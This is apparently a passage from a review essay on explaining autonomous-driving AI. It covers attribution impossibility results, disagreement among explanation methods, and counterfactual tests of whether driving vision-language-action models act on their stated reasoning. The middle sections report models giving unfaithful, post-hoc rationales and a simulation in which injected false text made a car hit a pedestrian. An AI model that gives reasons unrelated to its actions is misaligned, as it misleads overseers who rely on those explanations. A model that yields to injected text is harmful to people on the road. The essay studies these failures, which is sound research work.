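Rao measures a system's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its behaviour, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. His central theorem is that any explanation shorter than this by more than a fixed margin must differ from the system on at least one input. If the explanation matched the system on every input, it would itself be a program that reproduced the system's behaviour, and it would be shorter than the shortest such program, which is impossible.

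The theorem treats an explanation as a rule that predicts an output for every possible input. It does not show how many inputs the rule gets wrong, or which ones. For a network that reads camera images, the possible inputs include random static, and the only mismatch could be one of those images. A large network also need not be complex in Rao's sense, because a much shorter program might do the same thing. There is no general method for finding the shortest one. A short statement about a single event, such as "the car braked because a cyclist swerved", can still be true under the theorem.

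Rao then argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error at once. This is convincing if one wrong prediction on any conceivable input counts as more than negligible error, but much less so if the regulator cares about average error on real roads, which a single mismatch may hardly affect.

A second limit applies to feature scores such as those from SHAP, which divides a decision among named quantities. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scoring methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases. Second, if the features do not interact, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which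 adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a comparison input to the real one.

A hypothetical model uses only the distance to a pedestrian to decide how hard to brake. At 20 metres it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and its average over the comparison distances is 1, so distance gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The score would be the same whether the model braked harder at 18 metres or released the brakes completely, as long as the average stayed at 1. An engineer therefore cannot infer from a positive score that the model brakes harder the nearer the pedestrian is.

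Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose someone uses only a feature's score to choose between two claims about nearby behaviour, such as "braking would increase" and "braking would decrease". Their guaranteed chance of choosing correctly when the first claim is true, plus their guaranteed chance when the second is true, is at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that the comparison cases include values further away, and that the model could be any member of a fairly rich family, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

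These guarantees cover the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show whether SHAP misleads about a particular driving network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five datasets of tables and three of small images, none of them from driving, and trained ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The theorem also has exceptions. Feature scores correctly describe linear models, and a model's gradient (its rate of change at a point) correctly gives the effect of a small enough change.

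It does not rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone who runs the model *n* times with different values of a feature can detect whether the feature matters. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/*L*δ)ⁿ

where δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. The cost rises steeply when features have to vary together: for ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 per cent.

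Ranking features by importance poses a further problem when the features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In driving, the distance to a pedestrian and the time until the car reaches her usually rise and fall together. Two versions of the software might drive equally well, one relying more on distance and the other on time. A faithful ranking would have to change between versions, so it would not be stable. A ranking can still be faithful to a single, fixed version, but it may not hold after the next software update.

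*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate feature scores cannot be faithful for some functions, even very simple ones with one group of correlated features, whereas scores for whole groups can be. An explanation may therefore be safer if it scores "how soon the car would reach the pedestrian" rather than distance and time separately.

### When explanation methods disagree

An engineer who hopes to trust whatever several explanation methods agree on may find that they disagree about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the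 prediction up or down.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. One of their measures, rank correlation, is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and negative when the orders tend to be reversed. On a network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for text, where in most comparisons fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words appeared in the same position.

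For photographs, two methods that scored whole regions of the picture agreed far more than two that scored individual pixels. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, and a version of SHAP both scored regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages a network's sensitivity over slightly altered copies of an image, scored pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Larger units may make agreement easier, but the two pairs also used different methods, so the comparison cannot show whether unit size caused the difference.

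When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Neither is a good basis for deciding why a car hit someone. A company could also run six methods and show a court only the explanation that suits it.

Still, when explanation methods disagree, one may be right, or they may measure different things, such as how the output responds to a tiny change and how it differs from the average. Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control by training the model so that explanation methods agree. This would make the explanations more consistent, but developers would still need to test whether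 they were faithful.

### Do readable models drive worse?

To avoid these difficulties, Rudin proposes using interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her best-known evidence is a three-rule model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

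Making a model readable can even improve its accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could read the models, they were able to find and correct errors in the data, which helped far more than the choice of algorithm.

Rudin limits her claim to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A car's path planner may receive such data, including the distances, speeds and classes of nearby objects. But a camera supplies pixels, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. For vision, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

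The case for readable planners is reasonable but unproven. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that developers often confine learned methods to higher-level tasks, such as choosing a manoeuvre, and keep more predictable conventional methods as a safeguard. However, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that hand-written rules can make a car overly cautious. Language models might reduce the work of writing and revising such rules. In *ADRD* (2025), a language model writes the car's decision tree as readable code.

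*TreeIRL* (2025) describes a compromise that its developers have demonstrated in dense city traffic. A conventional tree search generates possible trajectories, and a component trained on data helps choose among them. An investigator could list the options the car considered, but would still need to explain the learned preference for one of them. The hybrid's ability to drive on real streets offers some support for Rudin's position, but its developers included the learned component because they wanted the benefits of both conventional search and learning.

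For driving from camera images, the evidence supports only Rudin's weaker claim. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a network to drive from a single front camera in CARLA, a driving simulator. They added a training term that encourages the network's internal feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. They report that interpretability improved, infractions fell, and the car completed more of its routes than leading competitors. But "interpretable" here means only that a person can see which regions were active, as in a heat map. Discouraging redundant features may have improved the driving regardless of whether it made the network easier to interpret.

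More recent work extracts recognisable features from inside a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an average path error of 1.40 metres for a single-camera planner that allows this, against 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three others. In these open-loop tests, the researchers compared predicted paths with recorded ones, so the planner never had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. In *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), researchers identified the concepts that influenced a network's scores for possible trajectories, then used them to improve its driving without retraining it. This resembles Rudin's experience with the electrical grid. But both networks remain as complex as before, and any short account of either can still be wrong.

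None of these studies compares a fully readable camera-based car with an opaque one on the same roads, so the effect of readability on driving accuracy is unknown. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help by requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task.

### How to simplify without falsifying

The writer of a short explanation can avoid many of these problems by first stating the question it answers. "Why did the car brake?" and "Why did it brake so late?" have to be answered with different causes. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise engineers to define the task precisely, then choose a method that addresses it directly. In the invented example, a passenger who asks why the car has just stopped needs to hear about the person in front of it, while a regulator who asks whether it stops reliably needs to know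 about its failures.

The writer can then group details, as long as everything in a group affects the decision in the same way. For example, the writer can merge the distance to a pedestrian and the time until the car reaches her into "how close she was" without harm, but merging daytime and nighttime approaches into "approaches to pedestrians" concealed the 80 failures. A simple check is to split each group by an obvious factor, such as lighting, weather or speed, and see whether the statement is true of both halves.

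The account should also state its scope. Rao suggests defining, for each purpose, the relevant set of inputs, the largest tolerable error, the acceptable kinds of explanation and a limit on their complexity. A passenger does not need all of this, but should not be told "it brakes for pedestrians" if the evidence covers only daylight. If the statement comes from a surrogate model, calling it a summary of predictions, as Rudin does, warns readers that it may not give the system's reasons.

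Known exceptions belong beside the rule they qualify, with counts and totals, because "rare failures at night" could mean 80 in 200 or 80 in a million. Unknown exceptions can only come to light through sampling aimed at unusual conditions. For the regulator, an honest short account might read:

"In 10,000 recorded approaches to pedestrians, the system braked in 9,790 of 9,800 cases by day and 120 of 200 at night. Of the 80 night failures, 76 happened on unlit streets. The recordings include no snow or fog."

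## Do driving models act on the reasons they state?

A driving VLA might write "slow down for the pedestrian at the crosswalk" and then output a trajectory that slows down. That sentence could be faithful in two ways. The model might have used it to plan the trajectory. Or the pedestrian might have caused the sentence and the slowing separately, in which case the sentence would play no part in the driving but would still name the right cause, as when a driver brakes by reflex and then correctly explains why.

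If a model says the car is slowing for a pedestrian, that explanation is unfaithful if the car would have slowed in the same way without the pedestrian, perhaps because it was approaching a junction. Nobody can detect this by reading the text and watching the car, because the words match the movement either way. Researchers have therefore changed the text or the images and measured the effect on the trajectory.

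### From images to text to trajectory

A driving VLA receives camera images, the vehicle's recent motion and usually a navigation instruction. It writes its stated reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each on the basis of the inputs and the tokens before it. It then generates the trajectory as a series of waypoints. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the two steps as

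*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

Here *x* stands for the inputs, *c* for the stated reasoning and *a* for the trajectory. The symbol ~ means the model draws its output from the probability distribution on the right.

The trajectory can depend on the text, because *c* appears in the second step, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a developer trains the model to reproduce recorded human driving, and the images and recent motion already predict the recorded trajectory well. The network can then learn to drive accurately while making almost no use of the text, so that *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) is nearly the same as *p*(*a* | *x*). The text and the trajectory would still usually agree, since both depend on the same images.

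In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. They call this risk post-hoc rationalisation. In one driving model, OmniDrive, the trajectory planner does not receive the stated reasoning, according to Manalu and colleagues, so editing that text could not change where the car goes.

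The models that researchers have tested most closely do have a route from text to trajectory, but the routes differ:

| Model | Stated reasoning | How it generates the trajectory | Route from text to trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | A structured account of the scene and the reason for the action | Picks short movements from a fixed list, one after another | The movements continue the same sequence as the text |
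| ORION | Answers to three questions: what the scene is, which objects matter and what to do | A planner works from a "planning token", a list of numbers | The planning token summarises the images and the answers |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 (NVIDIA) | Usually one sentence that links a cause to a manoeuvre | A separate component refines random numbers into waypoints over several steps | That component reads the network's stored representations of both the images and the sentence |

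AutoVLA's design looks the most promising for faithfulness, because the model generates its movements as a direct continuation of its reasons. In ORION, the answers reach the planner only after the network has compressed them together with the camera input. In either design the text could influence the driving, but how much it does depends on what the network learned in training.

### Changing the words and keeping the scene

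Manalu and colleagues measured that influence in all four models with an intervention test. For each scene, it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and keep its text and trajectory.
2. Feed the same text back in through the route that the edits will use, to check the procedure itself.
3. Replace the text with an edited version. Keep the images, motion history, navigation instruction and random seed the same, and let the model generate only a new trajectory.
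4. Repeat step 3 with a harmless paraphrase of the original text.
5. Measure how far each new trajectory lies from the original, and subtract the paraphrase's effect from the edit's.

The subtraction matters because a network can react to any change of wording. If "slow down for the pedestrian" becomes "reduce speed because of the person on foot", a faithful model should plan nearly the same trajectory. Any change in trajectory after such a paraphrase is a reaction to wording, so only change beyond that amount counts as a reaction to meaning.

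The distance between two trajectories is the average gap between their corresponding waypoints:

ADE(*a*, *a*′) = (1/*H*) Σ ‖*w*ₕ − *w*′ₕ‖

*H* is the number of waypoints, and *w*ₕ and *w*′ₕ are the two trajectories' positions at waypoint *h*. ADE stands for average displacement error, although here it measures a change, not a mistake. The effect of an edit's meaning is then

Δ = ADE(*a*_edit, *a*_own) − ADE(*a*_paraphrase, *a*_own)

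In an invented example, an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, so Δ is 0.6. To judge how large Δ is, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. If blanking moves it by 3 metres in this example, Δ is 20 per cent of the effect of blanking.

One language model wrote the paraphrases and some of the edits, and a second checked that the edits had really changed the stated decision. The researchers tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds written annotations to recorded city driving, and both Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset published by NVIDIA. The effects, in metres, were:

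| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.450 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.393 | 0.194 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.196 | −0.018 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
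| Blank the cameras | 2.37 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of normal text than on its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had, on average, 15.7 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had only 3.3 per cent. Rewriting the decision moved ORION's trajectory slightly less than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA's promising design therefore did not make it act on its reasons. Manalu and colleagues repeated the test on PhysicalAI-AV and AutoVLA behaved in much the same way, so the result was not peculiar to DriveLM.

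Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. All three edits that changed the decision (rewriting, swapping and negating it) moved the model's trajectory, by 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Alpamayo-R1, the earlier version, responded about as strongly to the rewritten decision (15 per cent) but hardly at all to the swapped and negated ones.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text barely changed its plan, which suggests that the model didn't need the text to work out what to do. In most scenes, the images and recent motion seem to have been enough, and the text mattered mainly when it contradicted them. The text can therefore make the car drive wrongly without being the reason for its normal behaviour.

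The test also doesn't check whether the trajectory moved as the text instructed, because ADE measures only how far it moved. If an edit changes "left" to "right" and the new trajectory goes further left, the distance still counts as a response to meaning.

### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues tested direction separately, using the models' unedited text. For every scene in which a model's text gave its direction as left or right, they checked which side its trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The Alpamayo models were close to chance, with matches in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1.

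Alpamayo's poor figures may exaggerate the problem. Many of the quoted Alpamayo statements describe a small nudge within the lane, such as moving right to pass a stopped truck. A car that nudges right as stated can still finish to the left of its original heading if the road bends left. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns, where this mismatch rarely occurs.

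AutoVLA's score could also mislead in the other direction. The model's path nearly always matched the one it described, but changing the description barely altered the path. The navigation instruction is a likely explanation. A model instructed to turn left at the next junction can output "left" and steer left without either output depending on the other.

The same pattern appeared in ORION when Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs tested it in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026). They set up scenes that each contained one important feature: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. They then compared the stated intention (speed up, hold speed or slow down) with the speed the model commanded, metre by metre along the road. ORION's text and driving agreed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's text and driving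 agreed nearly all the time in some scenes, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. The mismatch was partly due to timing, because the Alpamayo models slowed to a crawl early but kept writing that they should slow down.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced ORION's text and found that a passenger could not trust its reasons, although the evidence above suggests otherwise. They took one set of ORION's own answers that made it slow down and fed them back in at every step on an empty city street. The answers shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.43 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened it by 0.82 metres.

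The original answers described a clear road and recommended keeping the same speed. Injecting text that called for braking made ORION drive faster. When the text described a pedestrian blocking the lane and told the car to stop, ORION averaged 8.2 metres per second on the street, compared with 6.5 normally. Text about an animal in the lane or a red light also increased its speed.

ORION's planner had evidently learned to react to some property of the text, such as its length or the presence of certain words, but not to its meaning. The high agreement between its text and trajectories came from both depending on the same images. A consistency monitor, which flags disagreements between the two, would therefore detect few problems.

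This does not prove that the reasons ORION gives are false, since the pedestrian it mentions might still have made it brake. But other findings cast doubt on its text. When a pedestrian was standing or walking in the lane, half to nearly three-quarters of its answers mentioned objects that were not there, depending on the distance. In a sample of 126 sets of answers, 14 per cent contained contradictions.

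### Three verdicts on Alpamayo

Nguyen and colleagues came to almost the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. On the same empty street, a sentence telling the model to stop for a pedestrian in the lane shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence telling the model to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres. Feeding the model its own sentence did not change the plan.

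These shifts added up when the researchers kept injecting the text and let the simulated car drive on the altered plans. After 5.9 seconds, the sentence about a stationary vehicle had put the car 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, about a third of the route. The sentence about a pedestrian had put it 15 metres behind. The instruction to accelerate had no clear effect over that time.

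The text could also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly told the model that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model wrote its own text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. With a stopped car filling the lane, it stopped every time despite the false text. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override what the cameras show only when the obstacle is not visually prominent. Four trials per condition are too few to determine how prominent an obstacle must be for the car to stop despite the text.

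Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that the stated rationale had no influence on Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory. They used a recorded scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light, and gave the model five incompatible rationales in turn: a pedestrian was approaching, the light had turned red and the car must brake at once, the car should accelerate through, it should turn left, and it should turn right. The five trajectories were practically the same. They stayed the same when the researchers hid the images, the motion history or both from the model.

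The rationales had no effect on OpenREAD, another driving model in the test, when it had images. They had some effect when it had only its motion history, and a clear effect when it had neither images nor motion history. Chembu and colleagues call the stated reasoning in these models ornamental.

The disagreement about Alpamayo-1.5 shrinks considerably once the methods are compared:

| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
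|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded events | Simulated roads, mostly empty | One recorded scene |
| How long the altered text lasted | One planned trajectory | One planned trajectory, or every step of a drive | One planned trajectory |
| What they compared the effect with | Blanking the cameras | The same drive with the model's own text | Whether the five trajectories visibly spread out |
| Verdict | Weak | Strong | None |

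The CARLA simulator probably made Alpamayo-1.5 rely more on text, because NVIDIA trained the model on real footage and the artificial streets were unfamiliar. On an empty suburban road, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck and failed to finish in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues injected an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. They treat the effects they measured as an upper limit, since a model that interpreted the images better could rely less on the text.

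The text probably also had more influence because the road was empty, so nothing visible favoured a particular action. Natural scenes contain traffic, signals and bends that favour one trajectory. For example, the same false sentence that led the model to hit a pedestrian near the kerb had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the standard each study uses to call an effect weak or strong. In Manalu and colleagues' test, rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres and its final point by 2.1 metres. They call that weak because blanking the cameras moved the final point by more than 9 metres, although 2 metres is enough to determine whether a car stops before a crosswalk or on it. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of 0.35 to 0.39 metres strong because it was consistent, matched the direction specified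 in the text and grew over time. The distances cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but the two studies could be describing much the same behaviour.

Chembu and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others. The text had no effect even when the model had no images and no motion history, which left the text as almost its only guide. Neither a spread too small to see on a plot nor a bright green light outweighing the text would explain that. The injected sentences may not have reached the component that generates the trajectory. Running the same procedure on one of the empty simulated roads where text is known to change the driving would help check this. Until someone does, their result from a single scene is much weaker evidence than a result from 349 scenes.

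Alpamayo-1.5's text most likely affects its driving, modestly when the cameras give a clear picture and more when they do not. This makes the text more informative than ORION's, but also more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when reasoning influences driving, mistakes in the reasoning can cause braking and steering errors. ORION's text does not explain its driving, but a false statement in it will not change how the car drives.

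### Removing the stated cause

Researchers can edit a model's stated explanation to test whether the text influenced the trajectory. To check that the explanation gives the right cause, they have to change the scene, which they can do with counterfactual images.

Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had given as reasons: 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They located each object in every camera view and used image-editing software to fill in the background. They chose the software after five people compared three programs, selecting the one that best removed shadows and reflections along with the object. They discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. Each model then wrote new text and planned a new trajectory from the edited images.

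The new text never described the missing object as present or relevant, which shows that the models were not just reciting common hazards. The trajectories were less reliable. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. After the truck was erased from the scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The trajectory barely changed, so the truck cannot have determined the original one, and the new text did not describe the new trajectory. Manalu and colleagues do not count how often this happened, so the example does not show that the failure is common.

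Chembu and colleagues asked more broadly whether these models can tell which objects matter. They classified visible objects in 850 recorded scenes by whether removing them would change what the car does. A green light might be active, meaning that the car is proceeding because of it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, meaning that she would matter if she stepped out. A car parked out of the way is a distractor. Human reviewers checked every classification and corrected 46 per cent of the scene descriptions that a language model had drafted.

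The researchers turned these classifications into 7,285 questions for ten driving models and three general-purpose models. Guessing would score 45.8 per cent, and the best model, a general-purpose one, scored 70.6. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so its score partly measures how well it follows instructions. The driving models tended to treat irrelevant but eye-catching objects as causes. A model that makes this mistake when asked directly may also make it when it explains its own driving.

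The models' scores on the questions were almost unrelated to how accurately they predicted real trajectories (a correlation of −0.1). The models also struggled to change their plans when a question changed the facts, for instance by supposing that the light had been red. ORION planned essentially the same trajectory in 98.7 per cent of 1,000 such cases. But it also performed badly on unaltered scenes from this footage, with an average error of 8.1 metres, so its failure to adjust may be weak evidence of how it behaves on roads it can handle.

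### What else could determine the trajectory?

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose that a driving model's stated reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause its plan. The evidence so far fits this idea, which they call the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. They used recordings from nuPlan, a driving dataset, to build a large collection of questions and answers with reasoning that matched the recorded plans. They then trained models with different kinds of information missing.

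Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to how well the models planned, but they did much worse without the written facts about the vehicle's motion and its navigation instruction. Song and colleagues also found that the models attended mainly to those facts when planning. Attention weights are weak evidence about causes, as Kuznietsov and colleagues warn, but here the weights agree with the training experiments.

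Manalu and colleagues object that this method compares models trained in different ways. It shows that a model can learn to plan well without stated reasoning, but not whether a model that has learned to write reasons acts on them, because a model may use information that it could have learned to do without. Their own edits support the hypothesis for ORION and, mostly, for AutoVLA. Alpamayo-1.5 is at least a partial exception.

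A car's recent motion is a strong clue for planning because cars cannot change speed or direction instantly. A model whose input shows that the car has been braking for two seconds can predict further braking without detecting the pedestrian the car first braked for. If the model then recognises the pedestrian when generating its explanation, the explanation will sound right even though the pedestrian did not affect the current plan.

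Even blanking the cameras may have less effect than expected. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, degraded the visual input to a model called Impromptu-VLA by replacing images with random noise, removing them, blurring fine detail, or scrambling the positions of image regions inside the network. In every case, the model still received a written record of the car's last three seconds of motion.

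He and colleagues ran these tests on recorded drives and in a simulator. The model appeared to depend on its cameras more in some types of test than in others. Some kinds of damage hardly changed its behaviour, while others significantly affected safety. Measurements on recorded drives alone can therefore give an incomplete picture of what a model uses.

This makes Manalu and colleagues' percentages, which come from recorded drives, harder to interpret. If a model makes little use of its cameras, blanking them moves the trajectory only slightly, so an edit to the text looks important by comparison. The percentages are useful for comparing edits within one model, but comparisons between models should also use the distances in metres.

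### Training a model to act on its text

Reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to earn higher scores, might make the stated reasoning influence the driving more. According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA's reward for the Alpamayo models scores the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the driving, and the consistency between the stated reasoning and the trajectory.

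The paper that introduced Alpamayo-R1 describes training the model with reinforcement learning, and Chembu and colleagues take their account of the reward from that paper. But Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both report that NVIDIA's released version of R1 had only supervised training, in which a model learns to copy examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 had both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Anyone who tests the released R1 is therefore probably not testing the fully trained model that the paper describes.

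Alpamayo-1.5 responds to its text more than R1. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, the sentence about a pedestrian shortened R1's planned distance by 0.04 metres, about an eighth of the effect on Alpamayo-1.5. They credit reinforcement learning for the difference. Manalu and colleagues believe that the two models differ only in this final stage of training, which would make the comparison fairly clean. But Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and learned from more data. Any of these differences could have made the text more influential, so the benefit of reinforcement learning is plausible but unproven.

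A model can also earn a reward for consistency without its text influencing its trajectory, because the two can agree when both follow from the images. If 71 matches in 155 scenes is a fair measure, the reward has not made Alpamayo-1.5 consistent about direction either. Alpamayo-1.5 also answered Chembu and colleagues' questions far less accurately than the general-purpose model they treat as its starting point. They suspect that rewarding explanations that fit typical trajectories discourages correct but unusual ones. They base this on three models trained in different ways and acknowledge that it is not a controlled experiment.

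Developers could run an intervention test during training and reward the model only if changing a stated reason led to the matching change in trajectory. This would carry the risk that Nguyen and colleagues describe, because a model trained to follow its text would also follow it when it is wrong. Developers would need to make the text more accurate at the same time.

Another option is to shorten the text into something closer to a command than an explanation. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaced free-form sentences with two to six tokens from a fixed list. A right turn near a pedestrian might become "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard". The component that generates the trajectory can read these tokens directly. The team reports that sideways error at the end of a planned lane change fell from 1.62 to 0.65 metres.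 An engineer could easily test such a model by replacing "decelerate" with "keep speed" and checking whether the trajectory changes to match.

The tokens would give a passenger little detail, and the reasons among them are partly guesswork. XPeng's team created the training examples by extracting the manoeuvre from each recorded drive, using several vision-language models to generate reasons for it, and keeping the reason with the most agreement among them. Like the crowd workers who annotated videos for Kim and colleagues, the models had to infer the driver's reasons from what the driver did. A network trained on their output may therefore act on "decelerate" but give the wrong hazard as the reason.

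Manalu and colleagues ran their intervention tests on recorded drives, as did Chembu and colleagues, while Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator. None of the tests took place on a public road, and all three groups used publicly available model weights. A manufacturer that puts a driving VLA into a car may train it further, give it different sensors or add a separate safety system that can override the model's trajectory. Any of these changes could alter how much the stated reasoning affects the car's driving, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests on the exact version used in the car.

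## What do simpler explanations do for passengers?

A passenger hears or reads an explanation, looks through the windscreen and forms an opinion. She cannot edit the car's stated reasoning to see whether the trajectory changes. Researchers have mostly measured her opinion, but an explanation could do four things for her: leave her satisfied with it, make her trust the car, help her predict the car's next action correctly, or help her decide correctly whether to intervene, for instance by braking or pressing a stop button. Satisfaction and trust are attitudes that a false explanation can also produce, whereas a prediction or a decision to intervene can be right or wrong.

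### What the car is doing, and why

An early experiment suggested that people may not like the explanation that helps them most. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked by itself when a hazard such as a jaywalker appeared, but the students did the rest of the driving, so the experiment tested driver assistance rather than full autonomy. One group heard no message, and the others heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead" or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

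Drivers rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when the message gave the reason. Drivers who heard both the action and the reason felt worst, which Koo and colleagues attribute to having too much to take in. But they drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for drivers who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the action alone encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car.

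The result is modest. Of six measures of safe driving, only this one differed significantly between the groups, and "Obstacle ahead" alone made no difference compared with silence. All participants were students aged 18 to 27.

### Vague explanations of an imperfect system

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked what happens when an explanation reveals that the car has misidentified something. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three automated rides of about four minutes each while a voice explained the driving.

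On one ride the explanations were vague. They called cars, motorbikes and bicycles "vehicles", pedestrians "road users", and traffic lights of any colour "traffic signs". On the other two rides they were specific, as in "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". The researchers inserted mistakes, such as calling a car a van, into one of the 22 explanations on the second ride and 12 of the 24 on the third, including one that described a green traffic light as switched off. They made sure that the mistakes never affected the driving.

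After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7. During it, they pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The averages were:

| | Vague | Specific, 1 in 22 wrong | Specific, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

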